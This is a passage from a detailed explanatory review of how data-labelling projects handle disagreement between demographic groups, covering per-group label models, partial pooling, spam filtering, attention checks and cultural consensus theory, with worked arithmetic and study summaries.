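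Giving the minority the majority's true label would score 80%, a baseline the paper doesn't compare with these scores. A plain majority vote would do about as well even with three labels per item, because 10% spam rarely changes the result. Separate labels therefore give a 10% group worse results until each item has about nine labels. For a 20% group, they score below the baseline with three labels per item and above it with five. These thresholds are approximate because the scores are somewhat noisy. The 30% group, for example, scores 0.99 with nine labels but 0.98 with 11.

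Most of the small group's errors seem to come from items that none of its members labelled. A single answer from an annotator who spams 10% of the time is right 95% of the time, because half of the spam answers are right by chance. In a 10% group with five labels per item, the 41% of items that a group member labelled should contribute about 39 percentage points of accuracy. Total accuracy was 72%, so only about 56% of the remaining items were right, compared with 50% from guessing.

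This is surprising, because NUTMEG's method for filling in missing labels should have done as well as copying the majority. Either the method worked badly on such sparse data or the scores don't include it. A project could avoid the problem by using the group's own label where one exists and the consensus label elsewhere. By the same arithmetic, this would give the right label for about 86% of items, compared with 72% for NUTMEG and 80% for the consensus alone.

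### When are separate labels worth it?

The comparison suggests a simple rule, which doesn't come from Ivey and colleagues. Let e be the share of a group's separate labels that are wrong. An accurate consensus is wrong for the group on a share d of items, so separate labels are more accurate when

**e < d**

With five labels per item, the error rate e was 0.28 for the 10% group, 0.15 for the 20% group and 0.08 for the 30% group. If those rates stay about the same when d changes, the smallest group would have to disagree with the consensus on more than 28% of items for separate labels to be more accurate for that group than the consensus.

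The rule is easy to misapply because errors in the labels also look like disagreement. As calculated earlier, a true disagreement rate of d appears as d + e(1 − 2d). Suppose the 10% group really differs from the majority on a tenth of items. If e is 0.28, the group appears to differ on 32%. That is more than e, so a project that used the apparent rate would separate the groups, even though the consensus would be right for the small group on 90% of items and the group's own labels on only 72%. The apparent rate is larger than e whenever e is below a half and d is above zero, so under those conditions a project that used it would always separate the groups.

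Shuffling the annotators into random groups of the same sizes helps here too. Random groups have no real disagreement, so their apparent rate is an estimate of e. The true rate is then

d = (apparent rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the example, that gives (0.324 − 0.28)/0.44, or 0.1. The estimate is approximate because a shuffled group mixes people with different opinions, which makes its labels slightly noisier than a real group's.

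The rule also treats all errors as equally bad. If consensus labels are right for a minority on 80% of items, they are still wrong on every item where the minority disagrees. Consensus labels can't help someone find those items, so that person might reasonably prefer less accurate labels that reveal some of them.

### Borrowing information from other groups

Partial pooling, which lowered the estimate from Walter's answer earlier, is a compromise between separate labels and a shared one.

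Suppose again that the younger annotators have clearly judged a comment "not offensive" and that the two age groups differ on a fifth of items, so the odds of "offensive" for the older group start at 1 to 4. If an older annotator with a competence, θ, of 0.9 then answers "offensive", the odds are multiplied by 19 and become 19 to 4, a probability of 83%. With a competence of 0.5, the same answer multiplies the odds by only 3, for a probability of 43%.

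| Answers from the older group | Probability of "offensive", separate | With pooling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% |
| One "offensive", competence 0.5 | 75% | 43% |
| Two "offensive", competence 0.5 each | 90% | 69% |
| One "offensive", competence 0.9 | 95% | 83% |

A single annotator can overturn the majority's label only if their competence is above 1 − 2d. This threshold is 0.6 when d is 0.2 and 0.9 when d is 0.05. The more often two groups agree, the more evidence it takes to conclude that they disagree about a particular comment.

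Pooling makes the labels more accurate on average, but it can also erase a small group's dissent. Suppose each comment gets one answer from the older group, from an annotator with a competence of 0.5. Separate labels would be right on 75% of comments, including 75% of those on which the groups disagree. Pooled labels would always follow the majority, because no single answer is strong enough to overturn it. They would be right on the 80% of comments on which the groups agree and wrong on the rest.

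Part of the problem is using one disagreement rate for every topic. The age groups may differ on half of all comments about age and on almost none about football. If d were 0.5 for comments about age, that single answer of "offensive" would keep its probability of 75%. A project could estimate d separately for each topic if both groups had labelled enough of the same comments on it.

### The pull towards the average

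The same trade-off arises when a project estimates an average rating for each group. *PEBS* (2026), a method for calibrating the reward models used to train chatbots, applies a standard partial-pooling formula to individual raters. The formula works for groups as well:

pooled estimate = w × group's own average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the true averages between groups, and V is the uncertainty in this group's average, also expressed as a variance. The estimate is the group's own average when w is 1 and everyone else's average when w is 0.

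Suppose τ² is 0.04, which means that group averages typically lie about 0.2 points from the overall one, and that ratings within a group have a variance of 1. V is then 1 divided by the number of people in the group who rated the item, so w is 0.8 for a group with 100 raters and 0.17 for a group with five. If both groups rated a comment 0.6 points more offensive than average, the pooled estimates would be 0.48 points above average for the large group and only 0.10 for the small one.

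The overall average may not represent the small group well either. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), a statistics paper on combining evidence across groups or studies, points out that groups with weak data are pulled furthest towards the overall average and contribute least to it. It finds that pooling is most likely to help when a group's own estimate is noisy and the overall average is close to the group's true value. A small group with unusual opinions meets only the first condition.

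Pooling a group with similar groups can reduce this bias. A model might estimate the opinion of Black women over 60 from other Black annotators, other women and other people over 60, then adjust the estimate using the labels from the few Black women over 60 in the data. Multilevel regression uses this idea. It estimates the effects of individuals and groups together and pools the uncertain ones.

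### Multilevel models of annotators

According to Xu and Jurgens, partial pooling is common in models of annotator disagreement and is the most expressive way to structure them. But many of these models pool information about annotators' habits, which is different from pooling a group's label for a particular item.

*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) introduced GroupAnno, a model related to Dawid-Skene. It estimates each annotator's error rates from their own labels and from the combined effects of their demographic groups. That would help estimate the error rates of Walter, the careless annotator in his seventies, if he had labelled only a few comments. But the model assumes one true label per item, so it treats a difference between groups as a bias to correct.

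An earlier paper, *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020), had 400 crowdworkers judge whether statements agreed with, disagreed with or were neutral towards a position on global warming. Only 21% of the workers were Republicans and 37% were women. The paper used a multilevel model to separate each statement's stance from each worker's bias and to measure how bias varied with the workers' backgrounds. This model also gives each statement a single underlying stance.

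*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* comes closer to what group labels need. In its main model, a safety rating depends on these things:

- the rater's race, gender, age and education
- combinations of race with each of the other attributes
- which round of data collection the rating came from
- a separate baseline for each rater and each conversation

In the model, race and gender mattered more in combination than alone. Compared with White raters, for instance, South Asian women were more likely to withhold a "safe" rating, and East Asian women were less likely to call a conversation unsafe. But including these combinations increased the share of variation in ratings explained by the demographic and data-collection variables only from 28% to 30%.

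This model lets the effect of race differ between rounds of data collection, which partly used different conversations. But within a round, it assumes that a group is stricter or more lenient by the same amount on every conversation, so it can't represent one group being stricter than another on some conversations and more lenient on others. The paper mentions a term that would let the effect of race vary by conversation, but the models it reports don't include it. Adding it would give a partially pooled estimate for each race on each conversation, which is close to a pooled version of NUTMEG's group labels. Estimating those effects would still require enough ratings per conversation, and DICES is one of the few datasets that might have them.

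Multilevel regression can also help correct for a lopsided sample. *Know your population and know your model* (2019) explains a survey research method called multilevel regression and poststratification, which estimates the opinion of each demographic cell, with pooling, and then weights the cells by their size in the population. Suppose that among people in their seventies, 60% of women and 30% of men would call a comment offensive, but nine of a project's ten annotators of that age are women. The unweighted estimate is 57%, so the group's label would be "offensive". If the population of that age is half men and half women, the weighted estimate is 45%, and the label becomes "not offensive".

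### People and labels

Many labels from a few people give less information about a group than the total suggests. When Maurer and colleagues repeated the original POPQUORN analysis with a separate baseline for each annotator, the estimated gap between Black and Asian annotators barely changed, at about 0.19 points, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160. Since standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 13,036 labels gave about as much information for this comparison as 1,000 independent labels would.

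More labels from the same 262 people would hardly help. A project with the same mix of annotators would need about 1,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Kraus and Kroll note that most language-processing studies that report a sample size used too few people for reliable conclusions.

A group also needs more labels when its members disagree with each other. In one DICES-350 conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters, so the two groups' majority labels differ. But a project that asked just one Black rater would have had a 30% chance of missing that group's majority view.

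If 70% of a large group holds an opinion, a majority of five randomly chosen members will hold it 84% of the time, and a majority of 15 will hold it 95% of the time. If only 60% of the group holds it, reaching 95% takes about 65 members. Ivey and colleagues' accuracy scores are probably too high for real groups, because everyone in each of their simulated groups shares one opinion.

Homan, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2022), in *Annotator Response Distributions as a Sampling Frame*, measured how little five answers reveal. For each of 6,393 image-label pairs, five people said whether the label fitted the image. All five agreed on 3,487 pairs. The researchers then simulated asking five new people about each pair. About 3,900 pairs were unanimous when the simulation assumed that the original answers captured every opinion, but only about 2,700 were when it allowed for answers that hadn't appeared.

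Annotators disagreed about the label "muffin". Homan and colleagues suggest that the word means a sweet cake to Americans and a flat round of bread to the British. With five annotators per picture, all five might say "yes" only because none of them is British.

### Collecting labels by group

Projects can avoid much of this by deciding who labels what. Kraus and Kroll recommend that, before recruiting anyone, projects identify the characteristics likely to divide opinion. For example, regular churchgoers may judge some items differently from other people, and a sample balanced only by age and gender could easily contain too few of them.

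Quotas ensure that each group has enough raters. For DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) defined 30 cells from two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups, and recruited 23 to 25 raters for each. The researchers split the full set of images among the raters in each cell, about 50 images per person. One pass through the set gives each image about 30 ratings, one per cell, with 15 from each gender, ten from each generation and six from each ethnic group. Even this design can't support a reliable label for a single cell, such as young Black women, on a particular image.

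Quotas don't help much if the project then assigns items at random and the group is still small. In a project the size of Ivey and colleagues' simulation, with 500 items, five labels per item and 15 minority annotators out of 150, random assignment gives each annotator about 17 items and leaves 59% of items without a minority label. Reserving one of each item's five labels for the minority would keep the total number of labels the same, with those 15 people labeling about 33 items each and everyone else about 15. The minority's labels would then be right about 95% of the time, compared with 72% in the simulation.

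Reserving two labels per item would also let minority annotators check one another, and would require 67 items from each of them. That is a modest amount of work, since Pei and Jurgens report that the median POPQUORN participant rated 50 comments in 13 minutes. The greater risk is that the quirks of 15 people would be mistaken for the whole group's view, so it would be better to oversample the group by recruiting more of its members than its share of the population. Any overall average would then have to give each member of the group less weight.

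Maurer and colleagues suggest that comments containing slurs against women should go to many women of different backgrounds, while items that everyone judges alike could get fewer labels. This saves money, but the items chosen for extra labels will divide people more than usual. A project that estimated d from them would overstate how often the groups disagree, so it should also send both groups a random sample of items.

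### More items or more labels per item?

With a fixed budget, more labels per item means fewer items. In Ivey and colleagues' simulation, 2,500 labels could cover 500 items five times or about 167 items 15 times. For a 10% group, the first option gives about 360 correct labels and 140 wrong ones, and the second gives about 148 correct and 18 wrong. A classifier might learn more from the larger set, but the smaller set is probably better for finding out which comments the groups disagree on.

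In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off for benchmarks that compare AI models with human ratings. They simulated human raters, a model whose answers followed the same distribution as the humans', and a worse model with noise mixed in. They then looked for the smallest budget needed to tell the two models apart reliably.

The number of labels needed depended on how the models were scored. When scoring compared only the most common answers, one or two ratings per item usually worked best. When it compared the full range of answers, many ratings per item worked better, and the total number needed was often smaller. In a simulation based on DICES, comparing the most common answers required 1,000 ratings, with one per conversation. Comparing the full range required 500, with the best result at 80 per conversation.

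Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, that the usual three to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. They also conclude that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) similarly found that collecting up to 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible for the same budget.

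These numbers aren't reliable targets for real projects. Five hundred ratings at 80 per conversation cover only about six conversations. That can work in a simulation where the worse model is worse in the same way everywhere, but a real chatbot might handle those six well and fail on a topic that none of them covers. The result also depends on the statistical criterion. When Pandita and colleagues sought the narrowest confidence interval instead of the smallest p-value, the best number of ratings per item fell to ten or fewer for total variation, the measure behind the DICES figure of 80. For KL-divergence, another measure that compares full distributions, it was 80 to 100. They also hadn't tested their recommendations on newly collected data.

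More importantly for group labels, the studies' rating counts combine all annotators. A project that assigns items at random would need about 100 ratings per item to get ten from a group that makes up 10% of annotators.

### Are 20 annotators enough?

The same problem affects Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos's estimate that 20 annotators per item are enough. They repeatedly drew random samples of annotators and measured how much their polarization score varied from one sample to the next. The variation fell as the samples grew, but adding annotators beyond about 20 made little difference.

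This measures how stable a score is when averaged over a whole dataset, not whether each group's label is right for each item. A stable score could come from thousands of unreliable group labels whose errors average out. The evidence for larger samples also comes almost entirely from DICES, where opinion was less divided than in the other datasets. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos say they can't tell whether the result holds elsewhere.

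Twenty annotators per item also provide much more evidence about large groups than small ones. A group that makes up half of the pool would have about ten labels per item. A 10% group would average two, and 12% of items would have no labels from it. The polarization measure requires at least three annotators from a group, and only about a third of items would have that many from the 10% group.

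## Can careless annotators be told from dissenting ones?

Labels alone can distinguish only a few careless annotators from dissenting ones. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig and colleagues tested three common filters on two datasets whose creators had already marked the spammers. At best, the filters worked for the lowest-scoring few percent of annotators. After that, each removal was more likely to exclude a sincere annotator than a spammer. Attention checks and written explanations can catch some of the remaining spammers, but careless annotators pass many of these checks and careful ones sometimes fail them.

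### Three filters and two sets of known spammers

A test like this needs the spammers' answers, which most projects delete. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and could use only two. One was DICES-350, where 19 of the 123 raters (15%) counted as spammers. The other, from *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), was a survey of 207 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about their experience of crowdwork. They answered 16 questions on a seven-point scale, and 40 of them (19%) counted as spammers.

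Each filter gives every annotator a score, and the lowest scorers go first:

- MACE uses its estimate of the annotator's competence.
- Cohen's kappa measures how often two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. The score is an annotator's average kappa with everyone else.
- CrowdTruth multiplies an annotator's agreement with other individuals by their agreement with the others' combined answer. Disagreement costs less on items that divide everyone.

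As a baseline, Fleisig and colleagues also removed annotators at random.

*CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) explains that this last score is meant to keep careless annotators from making an item look ambiguous, and to avoid treating annotators as careless when the item itself is ambiguous. This protects dissenters on items that visibly divide people, but it protects a small group much less. An item that splits people 90 to 10 looks clear, so the 10 percent lose points for their answer.

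The study measured how accurately each filter separated spammers from other annotators, as well as the entropy and mean absolute error of the remaining labels. Entropy describes how spread out the answers to an item are, from 0 when everyone agrees to its maximum when all answers are equally common. Mean absolute error compares the average label after filtering with the average among genuine annotators. If genuine annotators rate a comment 2.0 on average and the remaining annotators rate it 1.8, the error for that comment is 0.2.

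Removing nobody is 85% accurate on DICES-350 and 81% accurate on the survey, because most annotators are genuine. A filter beats that only if it removes more spammers than genuine annotators. On the survey, no filter did so at any setting. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa did when they removed fewer than 10% of the raters. They were most accurate at 2% to 4%, or about two to five people, so even then each removed at most five of the 19 spammers. CrowdTruth quickly became less accurate than removing nobody.

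As they removed more people, all three filters eventually also pushed the average label away from that of the genuine annotators. On the survey this began after they had removed about 5% of people, and on DICES-350 it happened fastest with CrowdTruth. The filters generally lowered entropy too, so the remaining annotators appeared to agree more. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators based on their labels. At spam rates of 15% and 19%, that limit leaves most of the spammers in the data.

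### Spammers who repeat themselves

Most of the spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. The rest gave nearly the same answer every time, which made them less random than genuine annotators.

The second finding, that conspicuous spammers usually repeat one answer, is partly true by definition in DICES-350, because giving every conversation the same label was one of the reasons Aroyo and colleagues flagged raters. The survey is a more independent test, since Huang and colleagues identified spam from what people wrote in required text boxes. The repetitive cluster is harder to see in the survey data, so the evidence for this finding is weaker than the evidence that many spammers blend in.

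Fleisig and colleagues also simulated random spammers, who clicked anything, and fixed spammers, who always gave the most common answer in the dataset. All three filters beat the baseline on random spam. On fixed spam, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets. MACE caught every fixed spammer in DICES-350, because its parameter for how an annotator spams, ξ, can represent someone who always clicks "no". But it failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer. Fixed spammers there matched MACE's estimate of the truth, so they looked more competent than genuine respondents.

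The study attributes the other two failures to the high agreement that comes from always giving the most common answer. This makes sense for CrowdTruth but is puzzling for kappa, which subtracts chance agreement. Someone who always answers "no" has a kappa of 0 with anyone whose answers vary. The failure may come from pairs of fixed spammers who give the same answer, for whom kappa is 0 divided by 0. If the software counts that as perfect agreement, these spammers raise one another's scores.

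### Two clickers in a small group

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG in a simulation where all the spam was random, the kind that filters handle best. Fixed spam could do more damage to a per-group model, because a small group has few careful members to contradict it.

Suppose Rose, Walter and Stan are the only annotators in their seventies. All three label the same 17 comments, which is about the average number per person in that simulation. Rose reads carefully and finds three offensive. Walter and Stan answer "no" to everything. A majority vote within the group would label all 17 comments "not offensive".

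NUTMEG could fit these answers in two ways. Walter and Stan may be spammers who tend to click "no", in which case only Rose's answers are evidence of the group's view. Or the group may find nothing offensive, in which case Walter and Stan are almost perfectly competent. Rose, who matches the group's label on 14 of 17 comments, would then have a competence of about 0.65.

A rough calculation with MACE's published priors favours the second, wrong explanation. The prior on ξ favours evenly spread spam, and 17 clicks on "no" aren't enough to outweigh it. If each person labels 100 comments, with a similar share of offensive ones, the calculation favours the right explanation. So the model can detect fixed spam, but it needs many labels from each person.

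If the model's estimate were wrong, carelessness would appear in the dataset as a difference between generations, and people in their seventies would seem not to mind remarks that younger people find offensive. This error would be less likely with a single-truth model, since careful annotators of other ages would usually contradict Walter and Stan.

No published study seems to have tested a per-group model on a small group with spammers who always give the same answer. Such a test would be easy to run, because Ivey and colleagues released the code that generates their simulated annotators, and only the spammers' behavior would need to change.

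### Checks outside the labels

An attention check is an item that tells the annotator which label to choose. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, put three of them in every bundle of 30 posts and discarded a person's bundle if they failed two. Such checks work well against people who give every item the same label. Someone who always answers "no" fails every check that asks for "yes", even if their other labels look normal. The checks work less well against random clicking, because with only two labels, a random clicker would fail at least two of three checks only half the time.

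Passing an attention check is weak evidence of careful work. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out that attention checks are easy to tell apart from real items, so an annotator can pass them and still do the real task badly. Pew Research Center found that 76% of bogus respondents in online surveys passed both an attention check and a check for answering too fast.

Time limits also have problems. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 41.5% of workers said that when a task sets a minimum time, they fill it by doing other things, and 22.4% said their work had been unfairly rejected for being too fast. Huang and colleagues advise against rejecting work based on time unless the speed is humanly impossible.

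Chatbots have made spam harder to spot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. Annotators can also use chatbots to choose labels. If two people in a small group pasted every comment into the same chatbot, they would tend to agree with each other, and a per-group model could overestimate their competence as a result. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* tried to detect chatbot use by flagging participants who selected and copied the text of a post.

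Careful annotators can also look careless because the model has put them in the wrong group. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 52% of workers said questions about age lead them to answer untruthfully, and 41.5% said the same about gender. If a 30-year-old annotator says she is 70, a per-group model compares her honest labels with those of people 40 years older. Workers lied mainly to protect their privacy, so explaining why the project needs the information may help.

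### Asking annotators for their reasons

Another way to separate error from disagreement is to ask people why they chose a label, then ask later whether they still accept the reason. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, did this for a task called natural language inference. Given one statement, the annotator decides whether a second must be true, must be false, or could be either. The procedure had two rounds:

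1. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements and wrote a sentence explaining each label. They could choose more than one label, and produced 1,933 explanations in all.
2. At least a month later, each annotator saw everyone's explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense.

A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accepted their own explanation on a second look. In one example, a text put the price of newspaper preprints as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement paired with it said they can cost as much as $5. An annotator called this a contradiction because the text gives the price in cents, but later rejected that reasoning, since a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. The label counted as an error even though two of the other three annotators accepted the reasoning.

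This rule protects sincere dissenters better than any of the filters, because a person who stands by an unusual answer keeps it whatever the others think. By this standard, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. Removing the explanations that their own writers had rejected raised agreement from 0.35 to only 0.50, where 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement was therefore sincere. Rarity was a poor sign of error. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of 100 crowdworkers had chosen them in an earlier study, only 35 of the 100 rarest were errors.

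The procedure is slow, taking about 41 hours per annotator for 500 items. It also relies on annotators who care about the answer, since someone who clicked carelessly in the first round could approve their own work just as carelessly in the second.

Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, tried to cut the cost by having language models write and judge the explanations. Of the 100 labels that their best setup ranked as most suspect, 31 were ones the annotators themselves had judged to be errors. In the original study, GPT-4 had found 46 such errors by judging explanations that people wrote. Zuo and colleagues nevertheless report that deleting the errors their models flagged improved a classifier more than deleting the ones annotators had identified.

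That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the classifier had to predict 100 crowdworkers' answers, including careless ones, so removing real errors from its training data could easily lower its score. Deleting the flagged labels also usually made its predictions match the full spread of the crowd's answers slightly less well. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may judge explanations better. But Zuo and colleagues warn that language models could introduce their own cultural biases and displace minority perspectives, and a better model would not necessarily fix that.

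*ToxiREX* (2026) applies a similar review to toxic comments, which are closer to the grandma comment. Its annotators sorted their disagreements into errors, differences of interpretation, and cases where both answers were correct. Before the review, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set compatible answers aside, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the annotators usually recognised the other reading as valid.

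Large projects can ask annotators to explain their answers on a sample of items. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected people's preferences between chatbot answers, required a written justification for 28% of choices. The project removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several quality checks.

### Checks that favour one group's reading

Known-answer items, also called gold questions, compare an annotator's label with one the project already treats as correct. On subjective tasks, they can screen out dissenting annotators along with careless ones. *FACET* (2023), an image dataset for testing the fairness of computer vision systems, kept out annotators with a "clear bias" by admitting only people who scored well on a training set. Whether that removes bias depends on who decided the answers in the training set.

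Agreement filters raise the same problem even when a project also uses attention checks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German TikTok comments, one annotator passed the attention checks but agreed very little with the others about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively (average kappa 0.13). The project excluded this annotator, who may have misunderstood the question or had a different idea of what counts as negative. The published figures aren't enough to tell which.

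A better method is to choose known-answer items that every group reads the same way. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) drew its hidden checks from posts on which annotators from all the countries in the study had already agreed. A project that compares age groups would need items on which the age groups agree, because items that countries agree on may still divide age groups. It would also need some items that everyone finds offensive, because an annotator who marked everything harmless would pass a check made up only of harmless items.

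Even a neutral attention check can remove more people from some groups than from others. Rettig and Blom (2024) found that attention in surveys varies with age, gender, education and the device people use, and warned that removing inattentive respondents is likely to bias the remaining sample. Weighting can correct an overall average for this, but it can't supply a small group's labels for items that none of its remaining members have seen. A project that excludes people from a small group should recruit replacements from that group and give them the same items.

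## Can groups be found from the answers alone?

Groups can be found from the answers alone if the annotators have labelled enough of the same items. People who share an opinion tend to give the same answers, so a statistical method can sort them into groups without using anyone's age or gender, and then infer a label for each group. These groups can fit the disagreement better than demographic ones. But they may also reflect spam or how people use a rating scale, and the number of groups depends heavily on how researchers set up the method.

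The idea comes from anthropology, where researchers scored people against their own culture's answers long before machine learning did.

### Grading people without an answer key

An anthropologist who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious doesn't know the local answers in advance, or which villagers know them best. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from the villagers' answers. Their cultural consensus theory defines competence as the probability that a person knows their own culture's answer. Someone who doesn't know it guesses, choosing each of the L possible answers with equal probability. This is the same assumption as in MACE when a spamming annotator is equally likely to choose any label.

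The calculation starts with pairs of people. If two people have competences D₁ and D₂, the probability that they give the same answer is

D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

The rate at which two people's answers match, corrected for lucky guesses, therefore equals D₁ × D₂. One pair gives only this product and not the separate competences, so Rose's and Walter's answers alone couldn't show who was careless. Three people give three products, which are enough to work out each person's competence. For example, if the corrected rates are 0.72 for the first and second person, 0.45 for the first and third, and 0.40 for the second and third, their competences must be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5.

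With more people, there are more equations than unknowns, so Romney and colleagues find the best fit with factor analysis, a technique for explaining many correlations with a few hidden quantities. They then use the competences to weight people's answers and infer the answer key, much as MACE does.

They tested this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences estimated without the correct answers correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from them. The inferred key was wrong on one question, about the star of *Spartacus*, because most of the students were wrong too. Even with four students, two of whom did poorly, the key was right on 37 of the 40 questions.

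As the *Spartacus* question shows, high competence means giving answers close to what most people say. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) give the same warning in *Carefully Considering Culture*, which scored language models alongside people who took the World Values Survey in ten countries. Some models scored higher than the people on some topics, but this doesn't mean that the models knew the culture better.

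Cultural consensus theory also includes a test of whether one key is enough. If everyone shares a key, a single factor should explain most of the pattern of matches, and everyone should have a positive value on it. Romney and colleagues look for a first factor several times as large as the second. When 24 Guatemalans sorted 27 illnesses into contagious and not contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%. When 23 of them sorted the same illnesses by whether they need "hot" or "cold" remedies, the two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first.

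The researchers then analysed the other 12 people separately, in case they formed a culture of their own, but again found no single factor. So if one answer key doesn't fit everyone, two won't necessarily fit either, because people may have no shared view.

Passing the test also doesn't prove that there is only one group. Suppose 40 annotators never guess, and eight of them belong to a group that disagrees with the rest on a fifth of the items. The first factor would still be about 7.6 times as large as the second, and everyone would have a positive value on the first. Romney and colleagues accepted a ratio of only about five as a good fit for the general knowledge test, so their test of fit could easily miss a minority of this size.

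### Several answer keys

Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, allow each culture its own key. Their model takes answers on a sliding scale from 0 to 1 and converts each answer x to log(x/(1 − x)), which can take any value. It has three parts:

1. **Membership.** Each person i belongs to exactly one culture, v. That culture's key gives item k the value Tᵥₖ.
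2. **Competence and difficulty.** The person privately judges the item as Yᵢₖ = Tᵥₖ + error. The standard deviation of the error is Eᵢ × λᵥₖ, where E belongs to the person and λ is the item's difficulty for that culture. A competent person has a low E.
3. **Response bias.** The answer the person gives, after the conversion, is Xᵢₖ = aᵢYᵢₖ + bᵢ. Here a stretches or squeezes the person's use of the scale, and b shifts it up or down.

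*Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) presents a version for ordered categories, such as ratings from 1 to 5.

The bias terms can correct for people who always rate a little too high, whom NUTMEG would count as incompetent. For example, if a group's value for a comment is 0.5, a careful member with a = 1 and b = 1 would answer about 0.73, and the bias terms can account for the difference.

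However, the same terms can hide a strict group, because adding a constant to all of someone's converted ratings doesn't change their correlation with anyone else's. If people in their seventies rated every comment more offensive by the same amount, the model could fit this as a personal bias that many older people share. The clearest evidence of separate cultures is disagreement about which comments are worse than others.

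Anders and colleagues prove that the correlation between two people's answers equals the correlation between their cultures' keys multiplied by each person's correlation with their own culture's key. If there are two equally common labels, the correlation between the keys is 1 − 2d, where d is the rate at which the keys differ. A single-truth model underestimates a careful dissenter's competence by this same factor.

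In a simulation with three cultures of 20 people each and 30 items, the model assigned all 60 people to the correct culture. Anders and colleagues report that it can recover a culture with only six members if there are 30 items, or one with 25 members if there are nine items. As in the NUTMEG simulations, the simulated people behaved as the model assumes.

In a test on real people, 66 respondents rated how important 30 habits are for good health. The researchers had to choose the number of cultures themselves, partly by looking at a graph of the factors, and settled on three, with 39, 14 and 13 members. The largest group rated avoiding genetically modified food as much less important than the others did. One of the smaller groups favoured animal products and the other didn't. Answers to a separate question gave the grouping some outside support, since members of the largest group said they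 were least concerned about healthy living. But three cultures fit only slightly better than two, scoring 8,996 against 9,001 on the researchers' measure, where lower is better.

### How many groups are there?

Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, built a model that infers the number of cultures. The model, infinite deep latent construct cultural consensus theory (iDLC-CCT), makes two changes to the model of Anders and colleagues.

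The first is a prior called a Dirichlet process. It gives the first culture a random share of the population, the second a random share of what is left, and so on, like breaking pieces off a stick. The first few cultures usually take up most of the population, but some is always left for another culture.

The second change deals with sparse answers. The model represents each item by an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces from a text or image so that similar items get similar numbers. Each culture has its own list of weights, and the key is

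Tᵥₖ = φₖ · ωᵥ

where φₖ is the item's embedding and ωᵥ is the culture's weights. The dot means that the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. What a group thinks of one joke then helps to estimate what it thinks of similar jokes, including ones that none of its members rated. When NUTMEG fills in a missing label, by contrast, it ignores the text.

Gürkan and Suchow tested the model on 40 sets of ratings, which covered jokes, foods, risks, leaders and impressions of faces. They trained it on about four-fifths of the items in each set and used it to predict ratings of the rest. On average it explained 41% of the variance, compared with 33% for the same model with a single key. It found more than one culture in every set, with an average of 4.8.

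These are probably not all cultures in any ordinary sense. The largest gain came from ratings of whether a face has long hair, where the model found seven cultures and the explained variance rose from 26% to 55%. For jokes, it found 12 cultures, but the explained variance stayed at 27%. People surely differ more about humour than about hair length, so some of the hair "cultures" may just be people who used the scale differently. For example, anyone who read the scale backwards would have to be put in a separate culture, because the model doesn't allow a to be negative.

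The number of cultures also changed when Gürkan and Suchow removed parts of the model. On the ratings of leaders, the full model found six or seven (the paper gives both figures). Fixing a for everyone left one culture, and fixing b left two. The model found eight without differences in item difficulty and ten without differences in competence. So a count of cultures means little without a description of the other differences between people that the model allows for.

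Embeddings did help when data were scarce. When trained on only 10% of the leaders, the model still explained 17% of the variance. But the version with a single key explained 15%, so having several keys hardly helped with so little data.

In *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, Gürkan and Suchow (2024) later dropped the embeddings and applied the model to a survey of 2,105 American adults. They report four cultures, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 members. One was consistently more positive about AI than the others, and another consistently more negative. These differences could reflect real outlooks, or a tendency to pick the high or low end of a four-point scale whatever the question. The second explanation is hard to rule out when a group differs in the same direction throughout.

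### Schools of thought

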